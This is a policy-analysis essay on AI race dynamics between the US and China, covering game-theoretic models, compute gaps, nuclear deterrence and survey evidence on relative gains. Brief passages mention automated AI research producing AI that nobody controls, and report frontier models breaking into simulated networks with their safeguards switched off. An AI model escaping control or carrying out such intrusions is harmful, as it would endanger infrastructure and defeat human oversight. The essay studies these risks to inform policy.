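They also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI having some chance of arriving in each round and the countries earning returns on their investments until it does. When D is 1 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable if a country earns at least 0.11 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. When the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 1. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. Accelerating might well also earn more than restraint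 before AGI arrives, and if it does, only a D well above 2 would make restraint stable. Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that including cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues add a difference in capability. In their model, introduced above, W is the advantage of winning and C is the cost of a catastrophe, both measured against a safe win worth 1. Two further variables measure how far one state is ahead and how uncertain it is whether superintelligence can be built. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. To support the 15 percent figure, they cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys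 make that figure plausible, but the researchers were not estimating how much danger comes from racing.

The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds", depending on these variables. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. The table applies their formulas with a W of 1 and little uncertainty about the technology.

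| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States equally capable | One state wins 90% of the time at equal effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A mutual pause is stable in Trust and in Safe Harmony, but in Trust it requires the states to trust each other. Subversion arises because the stronger state will probably win without cutting corners, while the weaker one has little chance unless it cuts them. At a C of 5, however, a mutual pause is more secure when one state has a large lead than when the two are equal. The stronger state then pauses whatever its rival does, and the weaker state, knowing this, also pauses because racing is too dangerous.

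Here a severe enough catastrophe can give a government reason to pause even when its rival races, because the state that pauses sometimes wins. If two equally capable states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, which lowers the risk to 12.3 percent. This reduction is small, which explains the high threshold of 8.9 given earlier for pausing alone. Tan's follower cannot prevent its rival's deployment, so it lacks this reason to wait.

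Greater uncertainty about the technology also favours a pause, because it makes extra speed less likely to decide the race. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of uncertainty, the chance that a state racing alone against an equal wins falls from 82 to 68 percent. By their formulas, the C needed for a stable mutual pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the C at which a state pauses alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

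The moratorium in the model is more like careful development than a ban, because one state still wins when both pause. Pausing is therefore more attractive than it would be if governments had to give up superintelligence altogether.

### When rivals can change their speed

A government can usually speed up or slow down as it learns what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this for two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and suggest their results might also apply to competition between the US and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

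Two firms level with safety research can stay safe by advancing together at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If both race instead, their profits grow faster by

(1 − g)(α − β)

If the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster threatens, is below this amount, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because racing is worth more than safety. Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race regardless. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so the leader can remove it for a while by slowing down. This costs the leader profit growth of

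(1 − g)α

and pays only if the hazard is greater. With a g of 0.5, an α of 2 and a β of 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Between the limits, they may race or pace. Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. (These figures assume a constant hazard; otherwise the same limits apply to a kind of average.)

High shared risk can therefore lead the leader to slow down, contrary to what Tan argued, because the leader can reduce the danger by doing so. Tan's case is closer to that of a firm that is behind, which cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. But if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may race forever, even when pacing would have been an equilibrium from a safer start, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

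A concern for relative gains would make this kind of restraint harder. If it raised α and β equally, the lower limit would not change, so the firms could still pace together at the same hazard as before. But the upper limit would rise, so it would take a greater hazard to rule out endless racing.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives a delay of any length if the hazard is high enough, but only a short delay if the hazard is moderate. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can stop only once, for good. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop eventually, because stopping gives the rival a reason to follow. If they learn this slowly, or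 each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, they may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can make matters worse, since each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

The paper opens with a public exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. People in a trust dilemma would say this, but so might someone who wanted to keep racing and expected no agreement.

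Firms and governments may differ in what they stand to lose. Fudenberg and Koh count only firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A government should care about that harm, but unlike a firm, it may also fear conquest.

A race can also have several causes at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch this to 69 months. The companies move faster than that partly because they are competing for a commercial prize and partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if full speed carries a 75 percent risk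 of catastrophe, and 44 percent if full speed carries a 25 percent risk. When only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow part of the way. A government that showed restraint might likewise get some restraint in return, but less than a binding agreement would bring.

### Telling preemption from a preference for standing

A race is weak evidence of governments' motives. Adding Grieco's k to Tan's model multiplies the advantage of leading over following by 1 + 2k, because the leader also enjoys being ahead and the follower also dislikes being behind. Because this factor is positive, it can't turn an advantage into a disadvantage, so moving first is still worthwhile once the prize reaches 1.25, whatever k is. A government that is certain its rival will deploy therefore makes the same choice whether it cares only about its own gains or cares greatly about its relative standing.

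The difference appears when the rival waits. With a prize of 5 and a D of 20, deploying then gives the government an average of −1 and the rival −4. A government with a k of 0 would wait too, but one with a k above one third would deploy, because its average lead of 3, weighted by k, outweighs its loss of 1. At a D of 100, a government would deploy only with a k above about 5.7.

The best evidence would therefore be what a leading government does once it is confident that its rival will not, or cannot, deploy for several years. A government that was racing only to avoid being second should slow down, while one that values being first for its own sake may continue. Continuing would not prove a preference for standing, however, because the government might think AGI is worth the risk. In the example, a government with no concern for its rival would go ahead for any prize above 6.25. To infer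 a preference for standing, one would need to know that the government considered the project too dangerous to pursue without a competitor, and that it trusted the evidence of its rival's restraint.

Slowing down would not rule out a fear of the rival's force either. That fear may be what makes coming second so bad, and a verified pause would relieve it while the pause lasted. The guarantee against attack discussed earlier would help separate this fear from a wish for standing. The behavior of a state that is behind is harder to interpret. In the Subversion outcome, a weaker state races against a rival that has paused. It may be seeking wealth, safety or the satisfaction of overtaking its rival, because W, the advantage of winning, includes hostility as well as military and economic benefits.

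## Whether a lead in AI can be turned into power over a rival

A government that races because it fears its rival will use force against it must believe that a lead in AI can be turned into force. It must also believe, as in Powell's model, that the losses from using that force would be small enough to make it worth using.

The clearest case of turning a lead in AI into power would be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals with little loss to itself. To gain one, a state would have to stay ahead for long enough, turn its lead into military or coercive power, and be able to use that power with little loss against a rival with nuclear weapons. If each step had an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of a decisive advantage would be 12.5 percent.

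### The gap in late 2026

The United States is ahead of China in AI, but the size of its lead depends on how it is measured. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. He counted only public models, and companies may have reached the same score earlier in private.

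Other tests show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of about two months. The model scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, against 96 percent for the strongest American model in the comparison, and 44 percent against 78 on a private programming test. The private test is probably the better guide, since developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen.

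The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The central estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

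Comparing single sites may be misleading, and two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put total data centre power capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a far smaller difference than between single sites. But those totals include data centres that do little AI work, and China's main weakness is in chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

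### How long a lead would last

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. A state that reached this point 93 days before its rival would make what used to be about two and a half years of progress before the rival's research sped up too.

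If the rival had enough computing power to follow at the same speed, it would still be only 93 days behind on the calendar. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage within about three months, or use it to stop the rival from catching up.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let a state dominate its rival. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The rival can also narrow the gap by training its own model on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. They report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while stopping a determined effort by a well-resourced state would require the fifth. If the rival stole the model two weeks after the leader had automated its research, the leader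 would have gained about 20 weeks of progress at the old pace instead of two and a half years.

But theft would not give the rival more chips. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that a state can copy a model for free but gets little from it without the computers to run it. Horinger could run roughly one copy of a stolen model for every 14 copies of the same model at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. America's lead in computing therefore seems more durable than its lead in models, though the rival might need only enough copies to defend itself.

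Automated research might also produce AI that nobody controls. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if people start this process at full speed with today's safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this as an argument against a decisive advantage, because a state can't dominate anyone with AI it doesn't control. So the process most likely to produce a large lead may also leave the leader unable to use it. A government that expects its rival to take this route should worry about an accident as well as conquest.

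### From better models to military power

Cyberattacks are probably the fastest way to turn an AI lead into power, because they need no new factories. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two newer models could break into a much better protected simulated network without human help. With their safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

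A lag of a few months could therefore separate a state whose attacks always fail from one whose attacks always succeed. AISI has estimated that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, near the top of the 4-to-7-month range. Differences in scores can be large even when the lag is short. In a joint British and American assessment in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

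Breaking into a test network is still much easier than disabling a country. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, and they note that power and water systems may run for years on software with known flaws. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. That record is reassuring about human hackers, but most of it predates AI systems capable of hacking.

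Other kinds of military power take longer to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn AI into military dominance. Much of a state's strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a better model doesn't immediately produce them. If a factory takes two years to build, a three-month lead in AI will end long before the factory opens.

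Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and they compare a state that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They may be right, but the comparison leaves out that the Spanish had local allies and the help of smallpox, and that the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state today, could not strike their attacker's homeland.

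### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter the leader

China, like the United States, has nuclear weapons, and even a much stronger enemy must consider how China could use them in reply. Nuclear deterrence usually rests on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by hiding weapons on submarines and moving launchers around on land.

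Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of power. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in other ways but could not overcome their nuclear deterrents. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome the deterrents too. They suggest that AI might do this by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, confusing an enemy about what was happening, or making missile defence effective enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

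An invented example shows how well this would have to work. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and the victim has 100 launchers with one missile each. If even one of them retaliates, the attacker loses 100. The attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances are independent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one survives | Attacker's average result |
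|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 100% | −90 |
| 99% | 63% | −53 |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| 99.99% | 1% | 9 |

An attacker that could destroy 99 percent of the launchers would still be very foolish to try. Missile defence could change this, since stopping nine out of ten surviving missiles would have the same effect as raising the share of launchers destroyed from 99 percent to 99.9. But the victim could build more launchers. With 1,000 of them, the chance of retaliation would return to 63 percent even if the attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

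The assumption that each submarine's survival is independent of the others' may not hold. A new detection method might expose all of them at once, or an unnoticed flaw in it might leave them all hidden. The attacker could not rehearse the strike against the real force, so it would have to risk its own cities on an estimate of whether the strike would work. This seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that AI will soon let a state use force against a large nuclear power with little loss to itself.

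AI could make nuclear war more likely without making it less destructive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that fast autonomous weapons might threaten a state's command systems and that AI might leave leaders less time to decide, though they allow that it could also improve decisions. A state that fears losing its weapons may keep them ready to launch at short notice and treat ambiguous signals as an attack. Both sides have good reason to fear these dangers, which give neither any power over the other.

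Subnuclear dominance is more plausible than a strategic monopoly. A government would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over fishing rights or a disputed reef, so its nuclear weapons would give it little protection in such a dispute. A rival with much better drones and cyberweapons might therefore win many smaller disputes, even if it never dared to threaten the state's survival.

### Sabotage by the state that is behind

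The state that is behind may also try to stop the leader from finishing a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state expects its rivals to disable its AI project if it makes a bid for dominance. They might start with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

Large data centres are easy targets. Cottier and Bye could study Horinger's cooling towers using images that anyone can buy, and a foreign intelligence service can presumably see more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still do damage. By this reasoning, America's advantage in computing is less secure than one would think from the figures, because much of it sits in a few conspicuous places.

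Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might work for a while but would probably not last. Better algorithms reduce the need for large data centres, so destroying one would matter less over time. If AI companies also became very good at resisting hackers and spies, a rival could attack them only with missiles, which could start a nuclear war. The threat of sabotage thus makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve and more dangerous to seek.

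### What a government has reason to fear

In the example based on Powell's model, k was proportional to the amount two states could fight over, and an amount of 20 gave a k of 2. If nuclear weapons protected all but 4 of the 20, k would be 0.4, and if using force were never worthwhile, k would be 0. The table applies these values to the earlier case of a government deciding whether to join a rival that will go ahead regardless.

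| What the rival could do with its lead | k | Highest acceptable extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing worth the cost of force | 0 | 4.8% |
| Win disputes too small for a nuclear threat | 0.4 | 8.6% |
| Take everything | 2 | 23.8% |

If coercion remains difficult, a government that seeks absolute gains has little to fear from its rival's lead in AI and should accept only the risk that its own benefits justify. If AI makes coercion easy, the same government may rationally accept about five times as much risk.

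Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar adjustment, but only to the payoff for racing alone. They first give a state 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But with these numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Their case would be stronger if they also raised the 0, since a lead that is hard to turn into power is less dangerous to the state without it. If that payoff were 2, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

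No government knows which row of the table is correct, so it has to act on what it believes. Suppose that using force would in fact never be worthwhile, but a government sees an even chance that its rival's lead would be decisive. Its average k is then 1, and it will accept an extra risk of 14.3 percent, three times what it would accept if it knew the truth. Roussel and colleagues also stress that states act on their perceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials unwilling to lag behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set when scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere.

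A lead can also endanger the state that holds it if a rival wrongly expects to be dominated. Even if the leading state's leaders have no plan to dominate anyone and doubt that they could, the rival has a reason to strike first. Goldstein and Salib argue that the weaker side may see a preventive attack as its last hope. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964 but did not gain the power to dictate to the United States.

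## Evidence that governments and citizens weigh relative gains

Most of the evidence on whether governments watch a rival's gains comes from trade. In the late 1980s, Japan was both an ally and an economic rival of the United States. It relied on American forces for its defence, so American officials had little reason to fear a Japanese attack. But Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in several advanced industries, and some Americans thought this dangerous. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, warned that the United States would soon find it harder to use its power if its economy and technology kept falling behind.

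### The American response to Japanese industry

In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno studied American policy towards Japan in three industries: fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) quotes his finding of "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in policymaking. The effect on the policies themselves varied considerably.

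The aircraft was the FSX, a new Japanese fighter. In 1988 the two governments agreed that their firms would develop it together from the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japan would learn enough to compete with American aircraft makers. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement and secured a share of the production work for American firms and tighter limits on the technology that Japan would receive. Concern about Japan's gains changed the terms of the deal but did not end it, and the new terms were rather like the side payments that Grieco described.

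In the satellite case, Japanese public agencies had favoured domestic manufacturers. The United States threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign firms compete to supply non-research satellites. In television, by contrast, the American administration refused electronics firms' request for federal money to catch up with Japan, although the firms' supporters argued that the same screens and chips would have military uses.

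Mastanduno explained these differences largely by what went on inside the American government. Senior economic officials believed that markets should decide which industries succeed, and helping television makers would have meant subsidies. The demand that Japan open its satellite market required no subsidy, and officials could defend it as free trade. In the FSX case, Congress could try to block the agreement, which gave critics a way to force changes. Similar worries about Japan therefore led to different policies, so one can't infer a government's k, its sensitivity to relative gains, from its final policy alone.

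It is also hard to tell why officials wanted to limit Japan's gains. Suppose developing the FSX together earned the United States 2, but what Japanese firms learned later cost American firms 3 in lost sales. The United States would be worse off by 1, and would refuse even if its k were zero. Latham (1996) argued in *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare*, a paper for the free-market Cato Institute, that trade disputes with Japan often arose because American firms had neglected the Japanese market and then wanted government help. Such firms have good reason to cite national security, since it makes a better case for help than their own profits do.

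Security may still have been part of the motive. Michael Chinworth, who studied transfers of military technology to Japan, observed that economic and security relations between the two countries had been closely connected since the American occupation. But fear of a Japanese attack cannot explain much of the American response. The Japanese cases therefore give some support to Grieco's complaint that Powell's model left out other sources of concern about relative gains.

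### Trade between military rivals

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argued that earlier studies had exaggerated how much states seek relative gains because they did not distinguish between policies meant to protect a state and policies meant to enrich it. He examined Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second, two pairs of countries with much better reasons to fear each other. He concluded that relative economic gains mattered little in either case.

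Liberman argued that when there are many great powers and alliances shift easily, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less with one of them. He also argued that cutting off trade can make a rival more dangerous. The United States went on selling oil to Japan until the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the sales stopped. Liberman's argument is less reassuring about a contest between two leading countries, because it assumes several powers of similar importance.

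Some states keep trading with each other after they go to war. Barbieri and Levy, in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, examined seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade. This counts against Grieco's expectation that k would be highest between enemies. Seven pairs is a small sample, though, and a real fall in trade can be hard to detect when trade already varies from year to year.

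Grinberg (2021) argues in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* that every gain from trade can eventually become military power, but some gains take much longer than others. A state at war therefore bans trade in goods that its enemy could put to military use before the war ends, and it bans more goods if it expects a long war or fears for its survival. In *Trade in War*, Grinberg adds that a state may keep selling even militarily useful goods if losing the revenue would damage its own long-term security.

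In the example based on Powell's model, k depended on r, the rate at which gains become military strength. Grinberg's argument implies that r differs greatly between goods and rises as a war grows longer. A government may not mind if its enemy gains more than it does from buying its furniture, yet still be very worried about the enemy gaining more from a technology that could reach the battlefield within weeks. Trade in ordinary goods may therefore be a poor guide to how governments would treat advanced AI.

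### What survey experiments find

Governments rarely have to choose between two agreements that differ only in what a rival gains. Researchers can give citizens that choice, or something close to it, by changing one detail of a hypothetical agreement and keeping the rest the same.

David Rousseau (2002) asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner. According to Yeung and Quek, Rousseau randomly assigned each person Russia, China, Japan or Canada as the partner. People were more willing to support an agreement with Russia or Canada than one with China or Japan. Fear of attack is a poor explanation, since Japan was an ally and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons. Respondents may have been thinking about economic competition, in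 which Russia was far weaker than Japan. Because every version gave the partner the larger gain, we can't tell from the answers how much the inequality itself reduced support.

Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) used twelve scenarios that varied the division of the gains, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans were most in favour of restricting trade when their country lost ground to a rich enemy, which is much closer to what Grieco would expect.

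A larger experiment found no such concern in the average American. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a national sample about trade in October 2013 and resurveyed 2,350 of them in December. Respondents read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a trade policy: Americans would gain jobs and the partner country would lose them, the reverse would happen, or both would gain. The number of jobs also varied. On a four-point scale, average support was almost the same in the two versions where Americans gained, at 2.78 and 2.74. Support was about 69 percent higher when Americans gained than when they lost. Only 22 percent favoured a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain jobs.

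The averages combined groups with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim measured each person's social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. People below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries, while people above it preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who thought that trade helped one country's employment at the expense of the other's also preferred the partner to lose. This belief about trade had a correlation close to zero with social dominance orientation.

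Yeung and Quek pointed out that when the partner loses jobs in this design, America's relative gain is larger but foreigners also suffer, and respondents may like the larger gain while disliking the harm. They tried to separate the two effects in a study of 1,733 Americans recruited online in August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China.

Some respondents read about a proposal to remove import limits, which would benefit both countries. Half of this group also learned that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. Other respondents read about a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and harm the other country. Half of them also learned that the other country's citizens would lose significantly more than Americans would gain. The table gives average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

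| Proposal | Partner | Without the extra information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits | China | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits | Unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 |
| Impose limits | China | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits | Unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 |

Respondents clearly disliked a larger gain for China. The smaller drop for the unnamed country could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and so could the difference between the two drops, which is about 1.6 times its standard error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Americans disliked China's larger gain than that they disliked it because the country was China.

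The results for imposing limits contradict Grieco's formula at any positive k. A heavier Chinese loss widens America's lead, which should make the policy more attractive, but support fell by 0.57. Yeung and Quek attribute this to altruism and to discomfort at being much better off than others. People may have a positive k when their country is falling behind and something like a negative k when it is getting ahead at another's expense. A government with a k of −0.2 when ahead would accept a risk of at most 7.4 percent for the earlier project that gave it 0.10 and its rival nothing, compared with 9.1 percent at a k of zero.

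There is less evidence from outside the United States. Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth*, compared Americans with Canadians, whose attitudes are less competitive. They found that competitive attitudes strengthen people's tendency to value their compatriots' jobs more highly and to disregard foreigners. This suggests that k may differ between countries, so Chinese citizens might not answer as Americans do.

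People may also object to unequal gains because they consider them unfair. Someone who rejects a deal as unfair because China gains twice as much might also reject one in which America gains twice as much, while someone who simply wants America to be ahead would accept the second deal. *Fairness according to Whom* (2025) examines how Black and white Americans differ in what they consider fair and how this affects their attitudes to trade.

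### Falling behind and taking risks

None of these experiments asked people to accept a danger in return for a relative gain. Jeffrey Berejikian connected risk-taking with relative gains in *The Gains Debate* (1997) using prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on individuals. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, often what they already have, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. Many people would rather have $500 for certain than an even chance of $1,000, but would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $500 for certain.

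Berejikian argued that states do something similar. A state pursues absolute gains and avoids risk when it sees itself as choosing among gains, but pursues relative gains and accepts risk when it sees itself as choosing among losses. If he is right, a government's k can change, and it rises when the government becomes more willing to take risks.

Berejikian studied the European Community in the negotiations that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer harms every country, no matter which one released the chemicals. The case is therefore closer to a shared catastrophe than a tariff dispute is, though the harm is slower and much less severe. He found that his model accurately predicted when the Community's preferences shifted and what they became.

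This is some evidence for the theory, but other explanations are also plausible. Falkner (2005) stresses that leading chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI helped shape governments' negotiating positions, and that they first opposed a binding agreement and later supported it. The Community's position might therefore have changed because the firms' interests did, even if its leaders saw their choices the same way as before. The Community was also divided. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) reports that Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands backed an American move in 1985 towards a binding protocol, which European industry opposed. These disagreements make it hard to say whether the Community saw itself as facing gains or losses.

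A concern for absolute gains may be enough to explain American support for the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States supported the protocol because a comparison of purely domestic costs and benefits favoured it. The negotiators reached an agreement despite any worries they had about each other's industries.

Prospect theory can still show why a government that sees itself falling behind might gamble. Suppose a rival is overtaking it, and doing nothing would leave it 4 units below its former position. A risky project would restore that position unless it caused a catastrophe, which would leave the government 100 units below it. A government that averaged the outcomes would accept up to a 4 percent risk of catastrophe.

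In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and that doubling a loss makes it feel only about 1.84 times as bad. They also found that people exaggerate small probabilities, so they weigh a 5 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 11 percent. The table applies these estimates to the example.

| Position the government treats as normal | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if it exaggerates small probabilities |
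|---|---|---|
| Its new, weaker position | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Its former position | 5.9% | 1.8% |

The possible outcomes are the same in both rows, but a government that has not accepted its decline tolerates more than twice as much risk as one that has, because it sees the project as a way to escape a certain loss rather than as a chance to gain. In the last column, however, both accept a risk of less than 4 percent, because they weigh a small chance of catastrophe so heavily. Prospect theory therefore gives good reason to think that falling behind makes a government bolder, but weaker reason to think that it makes the government reckless.

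The example contains no k, since the 4 could be entirely the government's own loss. Grieco's formula also made a weaker state more willing to take risks, but because its low standing left it with less to lose. The two explanations predict different behavior over time. Under prospect theory, a government would become more cautious as it got used to second place, whereas a government with a fixed k would be as willing to gamble after twenty years behind as after one.

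As with the cost of fighting in Powell's model, this difference is useful only if one can tell what a government regards as normal without looking at its decisions. Another limitation is that prospect theory describes individuals, and a cabinet or ministry may correct or reinforce its members' biases.

### How large k might be

Mutz and Kim's results allow a crude estimate of k. Their respondents paid little attention to the number of jobs, so one can count any gain as 1 and any loss as −1. In Grieco's formula, a policy that helps both countries is then worth 1, one that helps only America is worth 1 + 2k, and one that helps only the partner is worth −1 − 2k. Support differed by 0.04 between the first two policies and by about 1.1 between the first and last. If support rises in proportion to utility, the average k is within about 0.04 of zero, though sampling error could hide a k of up to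 about 0.2. Even if k were 0.2, a government would accept a risk of 10.7 percent for the earlier one-sided project, barely more than when k is zero.

But that average combines people who wanted the partner to lose with people who did not. Those who wanted it to lose must have had a positive k, but the experiment can't show how large, because the outcome they preferred didn't require giving up any American jobs. Even a k of 0.01 would make them prefer a gain for America alone to a gain for both.

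Mutz and Kim retell a folk tale about a choice that requires a higher k. God offers a peasant named Vladimir any wish, but his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much of it, and Vladimir asks to lose an eye. If each eye is worth 1, Vladimir loses 1 and Ivan loses 2, so Vladimir gains 1 relative to Ivan. His utility is therefore −1 + k, and his wish makes sense only if k is above 1. Psychologists have found people who make choices of this kind, though Mutz and Kim doubt that most people would.

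The experiment by Yeung and Quek also suggests a moderate k. After learning that China would gain significantly more, respondents still rated the removal of import limits 3.69 on average, above the midpoint of 3. If they took "significantly more" to mean twice as much, those who accepted the deal had a k below 1. But they were given no figures, so this estimate is little better than a guess.

Officials who deal with a rival every day may worry more or less than the public does about that rival's gains. In Mastanduno's cases, trade and defence specialists disagreed with economic advisers in the same administration, so a government's k may depend on which officials make the decision.

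None of these studies measures k for existential risk, and their results may not apply to it. Someone who would turn down cheaper imports to keep China from getting richer might not accept any extra chance of dying for the same purpose. Conversely, people who care little about Chinese gains from trade might care a great deal about a Chinese lead in a technology they expect to decide wars.

Researchers could ask officials or citizens directly for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept for a project that benefited their own country and its rival equally, and then for the same project if only their own country benefited. In the earlier example, answers of 9.1 and 16.7 percent would imply a k of 1. Researchers could also tell some respondents that the rival would be unable to attack, which would help show how much of that k came from fear.

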